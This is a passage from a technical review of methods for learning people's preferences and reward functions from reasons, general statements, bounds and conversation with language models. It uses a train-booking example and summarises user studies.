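The mushrooms in their experiments had six features with three values each. In simulations with perfect answers, the full method needed fewer examples than plain comparisons to learn an accurate reward function. Its advantage was greatest when only one of the six features mattered. This makes sense because a person who cares about only one feature is indifferent to the ones she doesn't name.

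The swaps are safe only if the traveller names every feature that mattered, and otherwise they can be badly wrong. Suppose she says that she prefers C to A because C is faster, which is true in that speed contributed most to C's lead. The machine concludes that price and comfort were irrelevant. In one swap, it exchanges the comfort of A and C and assumes that she still prefers C. In fact, the altered C has a utility of 0.56 and the altered A has 0.69. If the machine treated this invented answer as certain, it would keep 25 percent of the weight triangle, and C wouldn't be the best journey anywhere in that part. Peng and colleagues' training weighs each comparison against the others, so the invented one would do less harm, but it would still push the weights in the wrong direction.

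To test whether people can give this feedback, Peng and colleagues recruited 36 participants and split them into three equal groups. The first group only compared mushrooms, the second also compared them feature by feature, and the third did both and described the important features in words. Each person answered 30 queries. The third group's answers produced the most accurate reward functions, and the advantage was again largest when few features mattered.

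The group that compared features without describing them found the task harder (p = 0.02), was more frustrated (p = 0.01) and took longer (p = 0.03) than the group that only compared mushrooms. The group that also gave descriptions did not differ significantly from the mushroom-only group on any of these measures. Peng and colleagues conclude that describing important features is more natural than judging all of them. But by their account, the people who gave descriptions judged all the features too. An extra task seems unlikely to make the work easier, and with 12 people in each group, the difference could well be due to chance.

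The participants also worked from preferences they had been given, rather than their own tastes. The researchers gave them scoring rules for tasty mushrooms and trained them to calculate the scores. A second experiment, on booking flights, used descriptions from an earlier dataset, which people had also written to match assigned preferences. One person asked for "the longest stop and the fewest number of stops", which few real passengers want. These experiments show that people can name the features in a rule they have in front of them, but not that they can name the features behind their own choices.

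A later paper, *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), uses reasons to stop a machine from attributing a choice to the wrong feature. A robot that repeatedly sees someone choose a large red box over a small blue one may learn to prefer red if it isn't given a reason. Peng's method needs a list of features prepared by hand, so Hwang's team uses free-text reasons instead. A language model turns "because it picks up the large box" into a direction in the space where the machine represents behaviours. Training then makes the part of the reward along that direction explain the choice, and limits how much the rest of the reward can explain. They report up to 1.5 times the accuracy of other methods when the link between size and colour changed.

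*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a less encouraging result. Three people compared pairs of behaviours without knowing which training method had produced them. Adding reasons to ordinary preference training raised its share of comparisons won from 33 to 65 percent in one setting and from 23 to 67 percent in another. But ordinary training with a regularisation term, a general restraint on the reward function, won 68 and 82 percent without reasons, and 67 and 80 percent with them. Reasons therefore greatly improved ordinary training but did not improve regularised training. A study that aims to justify collecting reasons would need to compare them with a well-regularised learner as well as with plain comparisons.

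### Are stated reasons the real ones?

All these methods rely on the reasons people give, which may be rationalisations. Morris and colleagues trace this objection to an influential paper by Nisbett and Wilson. On that view, people are largely unaware of what drives their choices, and their explanations are mostly guesses or inventions after the fact.

The high correlations that Morris and colleagues found between stated and revealed weights don't refute this by themselves, since people might have inferred their weights from their own past choices. To test that possibility, they showed each participant's choices to an observer and paid the observer for reporting that participant's weights accurately. The participants were more accurate about themselves than the observers were, which suggests that they had some direct access to how they chose. They were also fairly accurate about the three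 attributes that mattered most to them, for which stated and revealed weights correlated at 0.71 and 0.80 on average in the two studies of homes, and at 0.42 in the study of films.

This is good evidence against the strong form of the objection, but it doesn't settle the matter for feature feedback. Participants reported their general weights, whereas people giving feature feedback report the reason behind one judgement. Participants also saw every attribute listed, so they were unlikely to be swayed by something they didn't notice. And they were much worse at reporting how they had combined the attributes, for instance whether they had ignored all but one.

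How much a false reason matters depends on the method. Dasgupta and colleagues' algorithm needs only a feature that separates the groups, even if it isn't the real reason. Suppose the traveller rejects overnight trains without beds because she can't sleep on them, but says that they arrive too early. If all those trains arrive before seven and no daytime train does, the machine will predict her judgements perfectly until the operator changes the timetable. Peng and colleagues' method requires more, because any feature she leaves out must be one she doesn't care about. Hwang and colleagues' method depends most on the reason being true, because it is meant to distinguish causes from coincidences, and a false reason would lead it to learn the coincidence.

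The robust algorithms solve part of this problem. If the traveller says "it's overnight" about a daytime train, the machine can detect the error and ignore the reason. If she occasionally gives a plausible reason that doesn't fit the groups, the algorithms' bounds still limit the number of mistakes. But these bounds are useful only when such exceptions are rare. If a quarter of all trains are exceptions, the bound for Sabato's simple method with four groups doesn't rule out the method being wrong every time.

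Habitual excuses are especially troublesome for RobustDFF. Dasgupta and Sabato consider it reasonable to assume that exceptions usually involve different features, unless something coordinates them, but a person with a favourite excuse repeatedly gives the same wrong feature. If the designer sets s too low, the machine accepts that feature. Setting s high enough to prevent this means the machine makes many more mistakes before it accepts her good reasons.

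A machine can also check a reason by asking another question. When the traveller says that she prefers C to A because C is faster, the machine can show her the two journeys with their comfort swapped instead of assuming what she would choose. She picks the altered A, so the machine learns that speed wasn't all that mattered. Her original choice, her reason and this answer together rule out all but 11 percent of the weight triangle. The remaining region still contains her true weights, and C is the best journey in 78 percent of it.

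## General statements of preference

A reason explains one judgement, but people also make statements that cover many options. The traveller might say "other things equal, I prefer the direct train", "if it's a night train, comfort comes first", or "ideally under 80 euros, never over 120". One such statement can replace many separate answers if the machine knows which options it covers.

"Other things equal" has a precise reading, often called by its Latin name, ceteris paribus. Under the definition in *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks* (Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles, 2018), one train is better than another if it has the preferred value of the feature in question and the two trains agree on every other feature. If trains have ten yes-or-no features, there are 1,024 possible trains. The statement about direct trains orders 512 pairs of them, because each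 direct train has exactly one counterpart that differs only in requiring a change. There are 523,776 pairs altogether, so the statement leaves 99.9 percent of them open.

A general statement of preference can add very little information. "Other things equal, I prefer the cheaper train" doesn't rank any of the four journeys above another, because every two journeys differ on at least two features. It doesn't shrink the weight triangle either, since the machine already assumes that no weight is negative.

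### From statements to inequalities

"Cheapness matters more than speed" is more useful because it concerns a trade-off. In *A Hybrid Approach to Reasoning with Partially Elicited Preference Models*, Ha and Haddawy turn statements of this kind into constraints on a numerical utility function. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be 1 if a train is cheap, fast and comfortable, and 0 if it isn't. Their function is

u = k₁x₁ + k₂x₂ + k₃x₃ + k₁₂x₁x₂ + k₁₃x₁x₃ + k₂₃x₂x₃ + k₁₂₃x₁x₂x₃

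The products let the value of one feature depend on the others. For example, comfort can be worth more on a slow train. The machine assumes only that "yes" is better than "no" on each feature, whatever the values of the other features.

Suppose the traveller would rather have a cheap, slow train than an expensive, fast one, other things equal. This has to hold for uncomfortable trains and for comfortable ones, which gives two inequalities:

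k₁ > k₂

k₁ + k₁₃ > k₂ + k₂₃

The machine can now rank options she never mentioned. In Ha and Haddawy's example, it can infer that she prefers a cheap, slow, comfortable train to a gamble among three other trains, because each of the three is worse. The gamble gives her an expensive, fast, comfortable train with probability 0.5, a cheap, slow, uncomfortable one with probability 0.3, and an expensive, fast, uncomfortable one with probability 0.2.

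In the linear function from the earlier sections, the product terms are zero and both inequalities reduce to k₁ > k₂, which leaves half of the weight triangle, as before. "Cheapness matters most" adds k₁ > k₃ and leaves a third of the triangle.

The stronger statement can lead to a worse booking, even though it is true. After the weaker statement, the machine booked C whether it picked the journey most likely to be best or the one with the highest average utility. In the third of the triangle that remains after the stronger statement, C is best in 49 percent of the area and A in 48 percent, so the first rule still picks C. But A now has a slightly higher average utility, 0.67 compared with 0.66, so the second rule picks A and she loses 0.07 in utility. This happens because "matters most" also fits people who care about almost nothing except price, and including them raises A's average relative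 to C's.

Without the linear assumption, the method requires much more computation. The function has 2ⁿ − 1 coefficients for n features, or 255 for eight. Ha and Haddawy's algorithm lists all the extreme points of the consistent set, and with eight features its worst-case running time grows as the number of inequalities to the power of 127. Checking a single pair of options is much easier because it takes only one linear program.

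"If it's a night train, comfort comes first" also concerns importance, but only for some trains. The machine can keep a separate weight triangle for night trains and leave the one for day trains unchanged. It still has to decide what "comes first" means. A third of the night triangle remains if comfort only has to have the largest weight, but only the comfort corner remains if any gain in comfort outweighs everything else. Under the stricter reading, a night train that scores 0.95 on comfort and 0 on everything else is better than one with the scores of journey C, but under the weaker reading it is better for less than 2 percent of the remaining weights. Patel (2016), in *Preference Handling in Decision-Making Problems*, compares five formal readings of comparative statements. These readings can order the same options differently.

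### Conditional preference networks

Sometimes a preference depends on the circumstances. The traveller prefers a seat by day and a berth by night. A linear utility function can't represent this, but a conditional preference network (CP-net) can. For each feature, it records which value the person prefers, other things being equal, and which other features that preference depends on.

| Feature | Depends on | Preference |
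|---|---|---|
| Time | nothing | day over night |
| Changes | nothing | direct over one change |
| Place | time | seat over berth by day, berth over seat by night |

These four statements order every pair of trains that differ in one feature. Alanazi and colleagues call such a pair a swap. Three yes-or-no features make eight trains and 12 swaps, and the machine can order other pairs by chaining swaps together. Start with a night train that has a change and a seat:

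1. By night she prefers a berth, so the same train with a berth is better.
2. She prefers travelling by day, so a day train with a change and a berth is better still.
3. She prefers direct trains, so a direct day train with a berth is better again.

The direct day train with a berth is therefore better than the night train with a change and a seat, even though they differ in all three features and she never compared them.

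The network doesn't order a direct night train with a berth relative to a day train with a change and a seat. To get from the day train to the night train by improvements, the machine would have to replace day with night at some point, which is never an improvement. To get back, it would have to add a change, which is never an improvement either. Five of the other 27 pairs are also unordered. The traveller may well have a firm view about this pair, but the machine can't tell from her four statements how she trades a change against a night on the train.

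The machine can easily find the ideal train by setting each feature to its preferred value, starting with the features that don't depend on any others. This gives a direct day train with a seat. If that train is full, the machine has to compare the remaining trains, and the network may not order them.

The network above is acyclic, so no feature depends on itself through a chain of other features. Alanazi and colleagues note that acyclic networks are always consistent, while cyclic ones may not be. Suppose her preference about time also depended on place, so that she preferred night in a seat and day in a berth. Starting from a day train with a seat, she would prefer to switch to night, then to a berth, then to day, and then to a seat, which would bring her back to the train she started with.

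### Learning a network from questions

A person is unlikely to describe her whole network, so the machine has to ask questions. In a membership query, it picks a pair of trains and asks whether she prefers the first to the second. It could also use equivalence queries, as with corrections. It would propose a complete network, and she would point out a pair that the network orders wrongly.

Koriche and Zanuttini proved in *Learning Conditional Preference Networks* (2010) that a machine can't learn acyclic CP-nets efficiently from equivalence queries alone, even if every example is a swap. Adding membership queries about swaps makes efficient learning possible. The number of queries then grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, so features the person doesn't care about add few queries. According to Alanazi and colleagues, the algorithm needs at most s + e·log₂ n + e + 1 queries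 for a network with n features, s statements and e dependencies. With 1,000 features, ten statements and five dependencies, the limit is about 66 queries.

Alanazi and colleagues doubt that people could answer the equivalence queries. They know of no real application in which a person, rather than a program, answers them, and they consider it unreasonable to expect shoppers to check a complete network of their own preferences. Their algorithms therefore use only membership queries. They have to ask about every feature, including those a shopper doesn't care about, because only her answers to these queries can reveal that she doesn't care.

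Their simplest algorithm assumes that each preference depends on at most one other feature. For each feature, it asks the same question twice, in opposite circumstances. To learn about berths, the machine asks whether she prefers a seat or a berth on a direct day train, and then on a night train with a change. She answers "seat" and then "berth", so either the time or the change must matter. The machine then asks about a direct night train. She answers "berth", so her preference depends on the time. Learning the whole network takes seven questions.

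When there are more suspect features, each further question rules out half of those remaining. With n yes-or-no features and e dependencies, the algorithm needs at most 2n + e·log₂ n questions. For 16 features and ten dependencies, that is at most 72 questions, although there are 524,288 possible swaps. No algorithm that asks only about swaps can guarantee success with fewer than 32 questions.

These numbers vary greatly with how many other features a preference may depend on. The table gives two measures for ten yes-or-no features. The teaching dimension is the number of swaps a perfectly helpful teacher would need to identify the hardest network. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of swaps for which every combination of answers fits some network. The number of random examples needed for approximate learning grows in proportion to the VC dimension.

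| Features a preference may depend on | Teaching dimension | VC dimension |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| One | 20 | at least 19 |
| Any number | 5,120 | 1,023 |

With no limit on dependencies, the teacher may have to go through all 5,120 swaps. This happens when the person's preferences have no conditions. If she always prefers direct trains, for example, the only way to be certain of it is to check every circumstance in which she might not. A network with as many conditions as possible takes only 1,023 swaps.

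All of this assumes correct answers. Alanazi and colleagues also consider a person who sometimes gives a wrong answer, and gives it again if the machine repeats the question. The machine can instead ask about the same feature in a set of circumstances that each differ from the original in one other feature, and take the majority answer. With 16 features and at most one dependency each, this works if no more than five of the 15 answers in any such set are wrong, but it increases the number of questions from 72 to as many as 1,080. *Query-based learning of acyclic conditional preference networks from contradictory preferences* presents another algorithm that tolerates contradictory answers, and tests it on synthetic and real data.

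### Exceptions the speaker didn't foresee

When the traveller said she prefers direct trains, other things equal, she was thinking of short trips. On a fourteen-hour trip, she would rather get out halfway and stretch her legs.

Rejecting a direct train because it arrives at three in the morning is a different case. Other things aren't equal there, so her statement doesn't cover the choice and isn't wrong. The machine does have to record arrival times, or it will treat the trains as otherwise equal and book the direct one. On the fourteen-hour trip, the two trains may differ only in the change, and then her statement is false.

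Adding trip length to the network as a fourth yes-or-no feature gives 16 possible trains. Her statement orders eight pairs of them, and the four pairs of long trips are in the wrong order. If the machine treats the statement as certain, it will get those four choices wrong. If she later picks a long trip with a change, no utility function fits both the statement and the choice. Ha and Haddawy's method can detect the contradiction, but they leave open how to decide which statement to drop.

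The machine could look for the exception by asking her to confirm the statement in opposite circumstances, as Alanazi's algorithm does. It would ask first about a short day trip in a seat and then about a long night trip in a berth. The second answer reveals the exception if it depends only on length. But suppose she wants a break only on long trips by day, because at night she would rather sleep through. Both questions then miss it. Four suitably chosen questions cover every combination of any two features:

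- short, day, seat
- long, day, berth
- short, night, berth
- long, night, seat

If the exception could depend on all three features at once, the machine would have to ask about all eight combinations. With ten features, it would have to ask about 512 combinations for one statement, which defeats the purpose of asking for a general statement.

Majority voting can introduce errors here. On a long day trip in a seat, she prefers to change trains, but she prefers a direct train in two of the three neighbouring circumstances, the short day trip and the long night trip. The vote therefore overrules her correct answer. Alanazi and colleagues exclude this case by requiring more than 2k + 2 features when a preference can depend on k other features, which means at least seven features for an exception with two conditions.

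A sensible compromise is for the machine to treat a general statement as strong evidence about ordinary cases and let a specific choice override it. The machine would also check with the person whether the statement holds in one or two unusual cases, preferably ones that are likely to come up.

### Targets and limits

"Ideally under 80 euros, never over 120" sets a soft bound, or target, of 80 euros and a hard bound, or limit, of 120. Unlike a weight, a limit rules out any train over it, however good the train is otherwise.

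*Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (Chen, Truong and colleagues, 2025) presents Active-MoSH, a method that learns from a limit and a target for each feature. It gives each feature a utility of 0 at the limit and 1 at the target, with a straight line between them. If the limit is 120 euros and the target is 80, a fare of 100 euros gets 0.5. Beyond the target, utility grows a quarter as fast, so a fare of 40 euros gets 1.25. Any value beyond the limit gets minus infinity. The machine combines the features' utilities using weights that it also has to learn.

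In each round, the machine shows a few options and the person moves one bound. The machine treats the new bound as an imprecise reading of the one she has in mind. It also infers that she ranks the displayed options by how close they are to the new bound, and uses the Plackett–Luce model to update the weights from that ranking. This second inference is questionable. If the traveller raises her limit from 120 to 130 euros, the machine infers that she is interested in trains that cost about 130, but she may only be willing to accept them.

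Limits have unforeseen exceptions too. The traveller might gladly pay 125 euros for the last train home, but a machine that applies "never over 120" literally won't show it to her. C-MoSH, a second component of Active-MoSH, relaxes one limit slightly and looks for options that would be much better in some other respect. The person can then decide whether she meant the limit strictly.

To compare kinds of feedback fairly, Chen and colleagues count the effort each one takes. A pairwise choice counts as one unit, and ranking k options counts as k units. Moving a bound counts as two, because the person has to choose a bound and then decide how far to move it. They also ran a study in which 21 people chose AI-generated pictures for a magazine cover, balancing realism against vivid colours. The table shows the average time per answer and the participants' average ratings from 1 to 5. The ratings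 for bounds refer to the version with C-MoSH.

| Feedback | Seconds per answer | Mental effort | Expressiveness | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | 2.8 | 2.75 | 3.20 | 3.83 |
| Full ranking | 11.5 | 2.25 | 2.58 | 3.50 |
| Partial ranking | 16.7 | 3.00 | 3.58 | 4.00 |
| Moving a bound | 9.7 | 3.75 | 4.25 | 4.50 |

Moving a bound took about three and a half times as long as a pairwise choice, although the unit count implies twice as long. By the same count, full rankings require more effort than bounds whenever there are more than two options, but participants found rankings the least demanding and bounds the most. They may have thought the extra effort worthwhile, since they also rated bounds highest for expressiveness and trust.

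Chen and colleagues repeated two of their simulations with effort units based on the measured times. They scored each method by the utility of the best option it had shown, as a share of the highest utility available. In a structural engineering problem, bounds scored 0.97 without C-MoSH, the same as pairwise choices, and 0.99 with it. In a radiotherapy problem, bounds also scored 0.97 without C-MoSH and 0.99 with it, while the other methods scored between 0.77 and 0.80. However, the simulated people had soft and hard bounds and moved them towards an ideal option they already knew, which favours a method that learns from bounds.

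The results with people are encouraging but less decisive. After two rounds, participants using bounds had seen better pictures than those using pairwise choices or full rankings, but both differences were borderline significant (p = 0.05). The advantage over partial rankings was not significant (p = 0.07). Participants were also matching a goal they had been given rather than their own taste.

Bounds helped most in a test on brachytherapy, a treatment that places a radiation source inside the body. An expert had 30 minutes per case to find a plan that balanced the dose to the tumour against the doses to five healthy regions. Chen and colleagues scored each plan relative to the one clinicians had approved for that patient. Plans found with bounds averaged 1.11, while plans found with the other methods averaged between 0.80 and 0.82. The test covered only three past patients, and bounds suit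 this task unusually well because clinicians already think in terms of targets and dose limits. A traveller with a fixed budget also has a limit in mind for price, but she may have none for comfort.

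## Preferences stated in conversation

A traveller with no comfort limit in mind can still write "I'd like to get some work done on the train". The designer decided in advance how the machine should interpret every earlier signal, but a language model has to interpret this one, and several readings are plausible. The traveller may care more about comfort than speed, which would leave half of the weight triangle. She may refuse any train with a comfort score below 0.5, which would rule out journey A but leave her weights open. Or she may want a table and a power socket, which none of the three scores covers. If the machine settled on the first reading, it would discard her true weights, which are 0.2 for comfort and 0.3 for speed.

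Conversation adds uncertainty about what a person meant to the existing uncertainty about what she wants. But it also lets her mention things the designer never listed, add conditions, or object that a question misses the point.

### Letting the language model do everything

The simplest design gives the whole job to the language model. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, tried this with GPT-4:

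1. The model receives a description of the task and the conversation so far, and writes a question.
2. The person answers in as many words as she likes, and the exchange continues for five minutes.
3. The model receives the transcript and a new case, and estimates the probability that she would say yes to it.

The transcript is the record of the person's preferences, and there are no weights. Depending on its instructions, the model asked open-ended questions, asked yes-or-no questions, or invented cases for her to judge.

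The 388 participants each worked on one of three topics: which articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. For comparison, some participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences and were asked nothing else. Others, working on the first topic, labelled real articles that the researchers picked either at random or to cover a range of subjects.

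Li and colleagues measured how much the model's probability for the person's actual answer rose. The model's questions did better than the written paragraph in 6 of 10 comparisons, or 7 of 10 when the score also rewarded speed, which is only a modest advantage for conversation in general. The evidence for yes-or-no questions is stronger because they did better on all three topics, although the study was too small to establish this for the loaf-of-bread topic. People found answering questions no more demanding than writing the paragraph, and often less so.

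The paragraphs about email addresses slightly worsened the model's predictions. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. People seem to describe their preferences better when they are considering a specific case.

A much larger dataset supports this. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed data from 1,396 people who said how much seven attributes of AI answers mattered to them and then rated 29,347 answers. Their stated priorities revealed little about which concrete features of an answer they rewarded. Their written comments were more informative. Length counted for less in the ratings of people who had asked for brevity, including in previous conversations, and for more in the ratings of people who had wanted longer answers.

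### Keeping the probabilities outside the language model

A transcript doesn't record how strongly the machine believes anything. In *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024) therefore split the work between GPT-4 and a Bayesian procedure, which assigns probabilities to possible weight vectors and revises them after each answer. Their system, OPEN, works as follows:

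1. GPT-4 lists ten features that might matter and ranks them by importance.
2. The Bayesian procedure starts with a bell-shaped distribution around zero for each weight, and makes it wider for features that GPT-4 ranked higher.
3. It considers pairs of options that each have two of the ten features, and picks the pair with the highest expected information gain, meaning the one whose answer should reduce its uncertainty most.
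4. GPT-4 turns this pair into a question and invents an example of each option.
5. The person picks an option, and the procedure updates its probabilities with the Bradley–Terry model.
6. GPT-4 scores new options on the ten features, and the procedure predicts which ones she will prefer.

Exact updating would take too much computing, so OPEN works with a sample of weight vectors, which Handa and colleagues call personas. Suppose it asks the traveller to choose between a cheap train with wifi and a fast, direct one. A thrifty persona has weights of 1 for cheapness, 0.5 for wifi, 0.3 for speed and 0.2 for directness, so it prefers the cheap train by 1.0. A hurried persona prefers the fast train by the same amount. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the probability of choosing the cheap train is 73 percent for the thrifty persona and 27 percent for the hurried one. If the traveller picks the cheap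 train, the thrifty persona then counts 2.7 times as much as the hurried one.

Handa and colleagues tested six combinations of question method and prediction method on news articles, with 39 to 48 people in each. Participants answered questions for five minutes and then made 15 choices between pairs of articles. Each combination was scored by its gain in prediction accuracy, added up over the conversation.

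OPEN scored highest, and both halves of the system contributed. Accuracy improved less when GPT-4 either made the predictions from OPEN's questions or chose the pairs for the Bayesian procedure to predict from. GPT-4 alone did better with open-ended questions than with pairs, but still fell short of OPEN. Participants who received the chosen pair as a list of feature codes instead of a sentence answered much less accurately.

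These results are now mainly of historical interest as a measure of what language models can do. A stronger model may be much better at inferring weights from a transcript. The explicit probabilities still have the advantage that a designer can inspect them to see which features drive a prediction.

OPEN can't learn about features that GPT-4 left off its list. If the list omits power sockets, no answer to a paired question will reveal that the traveller wants a socket, though she could say so in an open conversation. Handa and colleagues suggest that future work could add features during the conversation.

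### Reflecting before answering

Both of these designs assume that the person more or less knows what she wants. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, start from the view that people often form their preferences while thinking about them. Their system asks each person to define a value, such as "respectful" behaviour, for an agent that picks apples among other agents' orchards:

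1. The system groups recorded behaviours by similarity and shows her a typical one from each group.
2. She says whether each behaviour is respectful and why.
3. A language model guesses which features she relied on and suggests others she might consider.
4. She responds to the guesses and suggestions, and can revise her earlier judgements.
5. The system shows her the behaviour it is least certain about, and she judges and explains that too.
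6. The model then uses the whole conversation to classify new behaviours as respectful or disrespectful.

The conversation then serves as a personal reward model. Blair and colleagues tested this with GPT-3.5 in two studies, one with 21 people on the apple pickers and one with 9 people on whether a self-driving car should swerve in a moral dilemma. The comparison system chose examples the same way and also collected explanations, but it left out the reflective dialogue.

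With reflection, accuracy was 68 percent compared with 59 in the apple study (p = .002), and 65 percent compared with 53 in the driving study (p = .05). The apple figures are balanced accuracy, which gives respectful and disrespectful cases equal weight, so guessing would score 50. A single network trained on everyone's labels scored 48 percent in the apple study, which isn't surprising given how differently people understood respect. The participants used 12 features between them, and only one pair used exactly the same set.

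The system needed only four to six examples per person, but in the driving study the dialogue took more than 18 minutes on average, while labelling 50 dilemmas took about 12. At that pace, 30 labels would take about seven minutes. A small network trained on each person's 30 labels was right 79 percent of the time, though it had the advantage of a prepared list of features for each dilemma. In the apple study, networks trained on 30 labels per person were right only 59 percent of the time. Reflective dialogue therefore seems most useful when people mean different things by the same word and nobody has prepared the right features.

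### "Faster" and "further from the stove"

A few words about one proposal can be enough to convey a preference. Someone watching a robot can say "further from the stove" without describing her ideal movement or giving a number. *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to learn a reward function from such phrases.

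The machine first trains on pairs of movements, and each pair comes with a phrase describing how the second movement differs from the first. It represents each movement by a vector φ and each phrase by a vector ψ. Training makes ψ point from the first movement's vector towards the second's, so adding the vector for "faster" to a movement's vector should give the vector for a faster version of that movement. The phrases only describe differences, so this stage doesn't involve preferences yet.

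When a person then comments on a movement, the machine adds the phrase's vector to the movement's vector to get an imaginary improved version. It adjusts the reward function r to reduce

−log σ(r(φ + ψ) − r(φ)) − δ · average of log σ(r(φ + ψ) − r(φ + ψ′))

The first term treats the comment as a comparison in which the improved version beats the original. The second averages over other phrases ψ′ she could have used, and reflects the assumption that the change she asked for would help more than the changes those phrases describe. The number δ sets the weight of this assumption. In simulations, using both terms worked better than using either alone.

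Suppose the traveller sees journey D and says "cheaper". With a linear utility function and changes of equal size, the first term implies only that her weight on cheapness is positive. The second term implies that cheapness has the largest weight, which leaves a third of the triangle of possible weights.

But D is already fast and comfortable, so she could say "cheaper" even if she cared most about speed. With weights of 0.2 on cheapness, 0.5 on speed and 0.3 on comfort, raising D's cheapness to 1 would gain her 0.16, while raising its speed to 1 would gain only 0.10. If the machine assumes that people name the feature with the most to gain, "cheaper" leaves 77 percent of the triangle. The simulated people in Hirota's experiments similarly chose their phrases according to how far the movement was from their ideal. A nonlinear reward function, like the neural network Hirota and colleagues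 used, could in principle allow for this.

In the main user study, ten people taught a robot arm to pick up a spoon without hitting a pan. Each person gave 20 phrases and made 20 comparisons. Half the group started with phrases and half with comparisons. Every five rounds, they rated the best movement according to what the robot had learned so far. These ratings were higher overall with language (p < 0.05), and each answer took 11.3 percent less time because people had to watch only one movement. Nine participants found language time-efficient, while only one said the same of comparisons. But eight found comparisons convenient, and six found language convenient.

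These results are encouraging, but they come from only ten people, who had already practised one of the two methods in an earlier study of language feedback. In another study with ten people, choosing which movement to show produced slightly better ratings than showing movements at random, but the difference was not significant.

The method also requires training data collected in advance. For the kitchen, Hirota and colleagues collected 321 movements and 496 sentences, and the robot can interpret comments only about objects included in that data. It can't interpret a warning such as "be careful around that stove", because the phrase doesn't specify what to change.

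### Asking and stopping in 2026

More recent work trains language models to ask, instead of relying on instructions. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) values a question by how much its answer should improve the final result. For example, the machine could ask the traveller at the start whether cheapness or speed matters more. If she says cheapness, it books C, as it would have done without asking. If she says speed, it switches to D, whose average utility over the remaining weights is 0.033 higher than C's. Both answers are equally likely, so the question is worth about 0.017.

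They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on requests for images. They made each request by removing 1 to 15 details from a detailed description of a photograph. The model questioned a simulated user who knew the full description, then wrote its own version of the description. Its reward was the share of the missing details it recovered.

When the model could ask one question per missing detail, training raised this share from 27.7 to 78.2 percent. Without questions, it recovered about 14 percent both before and after training, so the gain came from better questions rather than better guesses.

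The trained models did less well at deciding when to stop asking questions. When that decision was left to them, they usually asked too few, and they recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less on average. This is understandable, because the number of questions was set for them during training. Training with simulated users who lost patience didn't clearly help, even when the model later faced impatient users.

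Pranav M R and colleagues then ran a preregistered study with 76 people and 456 conversations. Participants tried to reproduce a photograph they could see by answering a model's questions. The trained model helped them get closer to the photograph than the untrained one, with fewer questions and in less time. This is good evidence that training in simulation can improve questions for real people. But participants decided when to stop answering, and every question had a right answer in the photograph, which makes asking easier than when someone hasn't yet decided what she wants.

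*VISTA* (2026) shows that a machine can stop asking questions at a good point when they come from a fixed list. Using answers from the World Values Survey, its method stopped after an average of 8.1 of 131 questions and achieved 93.5 percent of the accuracy gain available from the whole questionnaire. An established adaptive-testing method stopped after 6.7 questions with 31.2 percent of the gain. This result may not carry over to free conversation, which has no complete questionnaire to measure against.

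### Assumptions, suggestions and the burden of questions

A language model can fill gaps in what a person says with its own assumptions. Handa's participants noticed this in the open-ended conversations. One complained that the chatbot ignored much of their input, "as though it had its own 'agenda'". Such assumptions are often unreliable. In the image experiment, the model guessed only about one in seven missing details correctly without asking.

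Handa and colleagues respond by tracking the person's preferences explicitly. This makes the assumptions visible and lets her answers override them, but GPT-4 still chooses the features and the starting ranking. As another safeguard, a prompt in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) tells the model to record what the user said as evidence for each preference and to leave out any preference without evidence. The model may not always follow these instructions, but a person can check the record, much as she can edit the preference profiles that Wojtowicz and colleagues tested.

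The wording of a question can also change the preference it is meant to reveal. Li and colleagues tested for this by comparing the final judgements of people who had talked to the model with those of people who had only written a paragraph. They found no shift, but they compared the proportion of each group who said yes, so changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

In Blair's apple study, the model's suggestions clearly changed some participants' definitions of respect. Blair and colleagues regard this as a benefit, because reflection helps people turn vague values into definite preferences. That is a reasonable defence when someone has no settled view, but the study can't separate the effects of reflection from those of suggestion. Participants labelled the test cases after the dialogue, so if a suggestion changed someone's mind, the system was scored as correct for predicting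 a preference it had helped to create. A better test would give people different suggestions at random and check whether their definitions shifted towards the suggestions they received.

The remaining worry is that the machine asks too much. Participants in Li's and Handa's studies didn't find the questions more demanding than the alternatives, and Pranav M R and colleagues reduced the number of questions needed. In *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026), people were most open to follow-up questions when they wanted advice or were doing creative or research work.

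Even two easy questions can have a drawback that people don't notice. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions such as buying a smart lock. Half answered two clarifying questions before the assistant made its recommendation, and the other half got a recommendation straight away. The researchers had prepared all the recommendations, and two of the three that each person saw broke a stated requirement. For example, someone who preferred to install the lock herself might get a self-installation plan that took two weeks when the brief allowed one.

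People who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood, but they spent less time than the other group reviewing each recommendation (55 seconds versus 81) and accepted more of the faulty ones unchanged (52 percent versus 39). Part of this difference may be justified, because their recommendations matched the preferences they had just given, while the other group's matched preferences picked at random.

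Comparisons within the group that answered questions give clearer evidence of reduced scrutiny. People in this group pointed out 37 percent of the faults in parts of the plan the assistant hadn't asked about, but only 23 percent in parts it had. A traveller who has just told the machine she wants a flexible ticket may therefore be less likely to notice that the fare is over her limit of 120 euros. Software can check that limit before showing her the booking, which is safer than relying on her to catch the mistake.

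## Behaviour as evidence and the combination of several signals

A machine can treat the traveller's behaviour as evidence of what she wants, even when she isn't answering a question. For example, she may accept a booking without checking it. In a demonstration, a person does the task herself, as when the traveller books her own train while the software records her choice. She can also stop the machine, for example by cancelling just before it pays for journey D. She can rephrase a request because the first reply didn't address what she meant, or give up and go to the ticket office.

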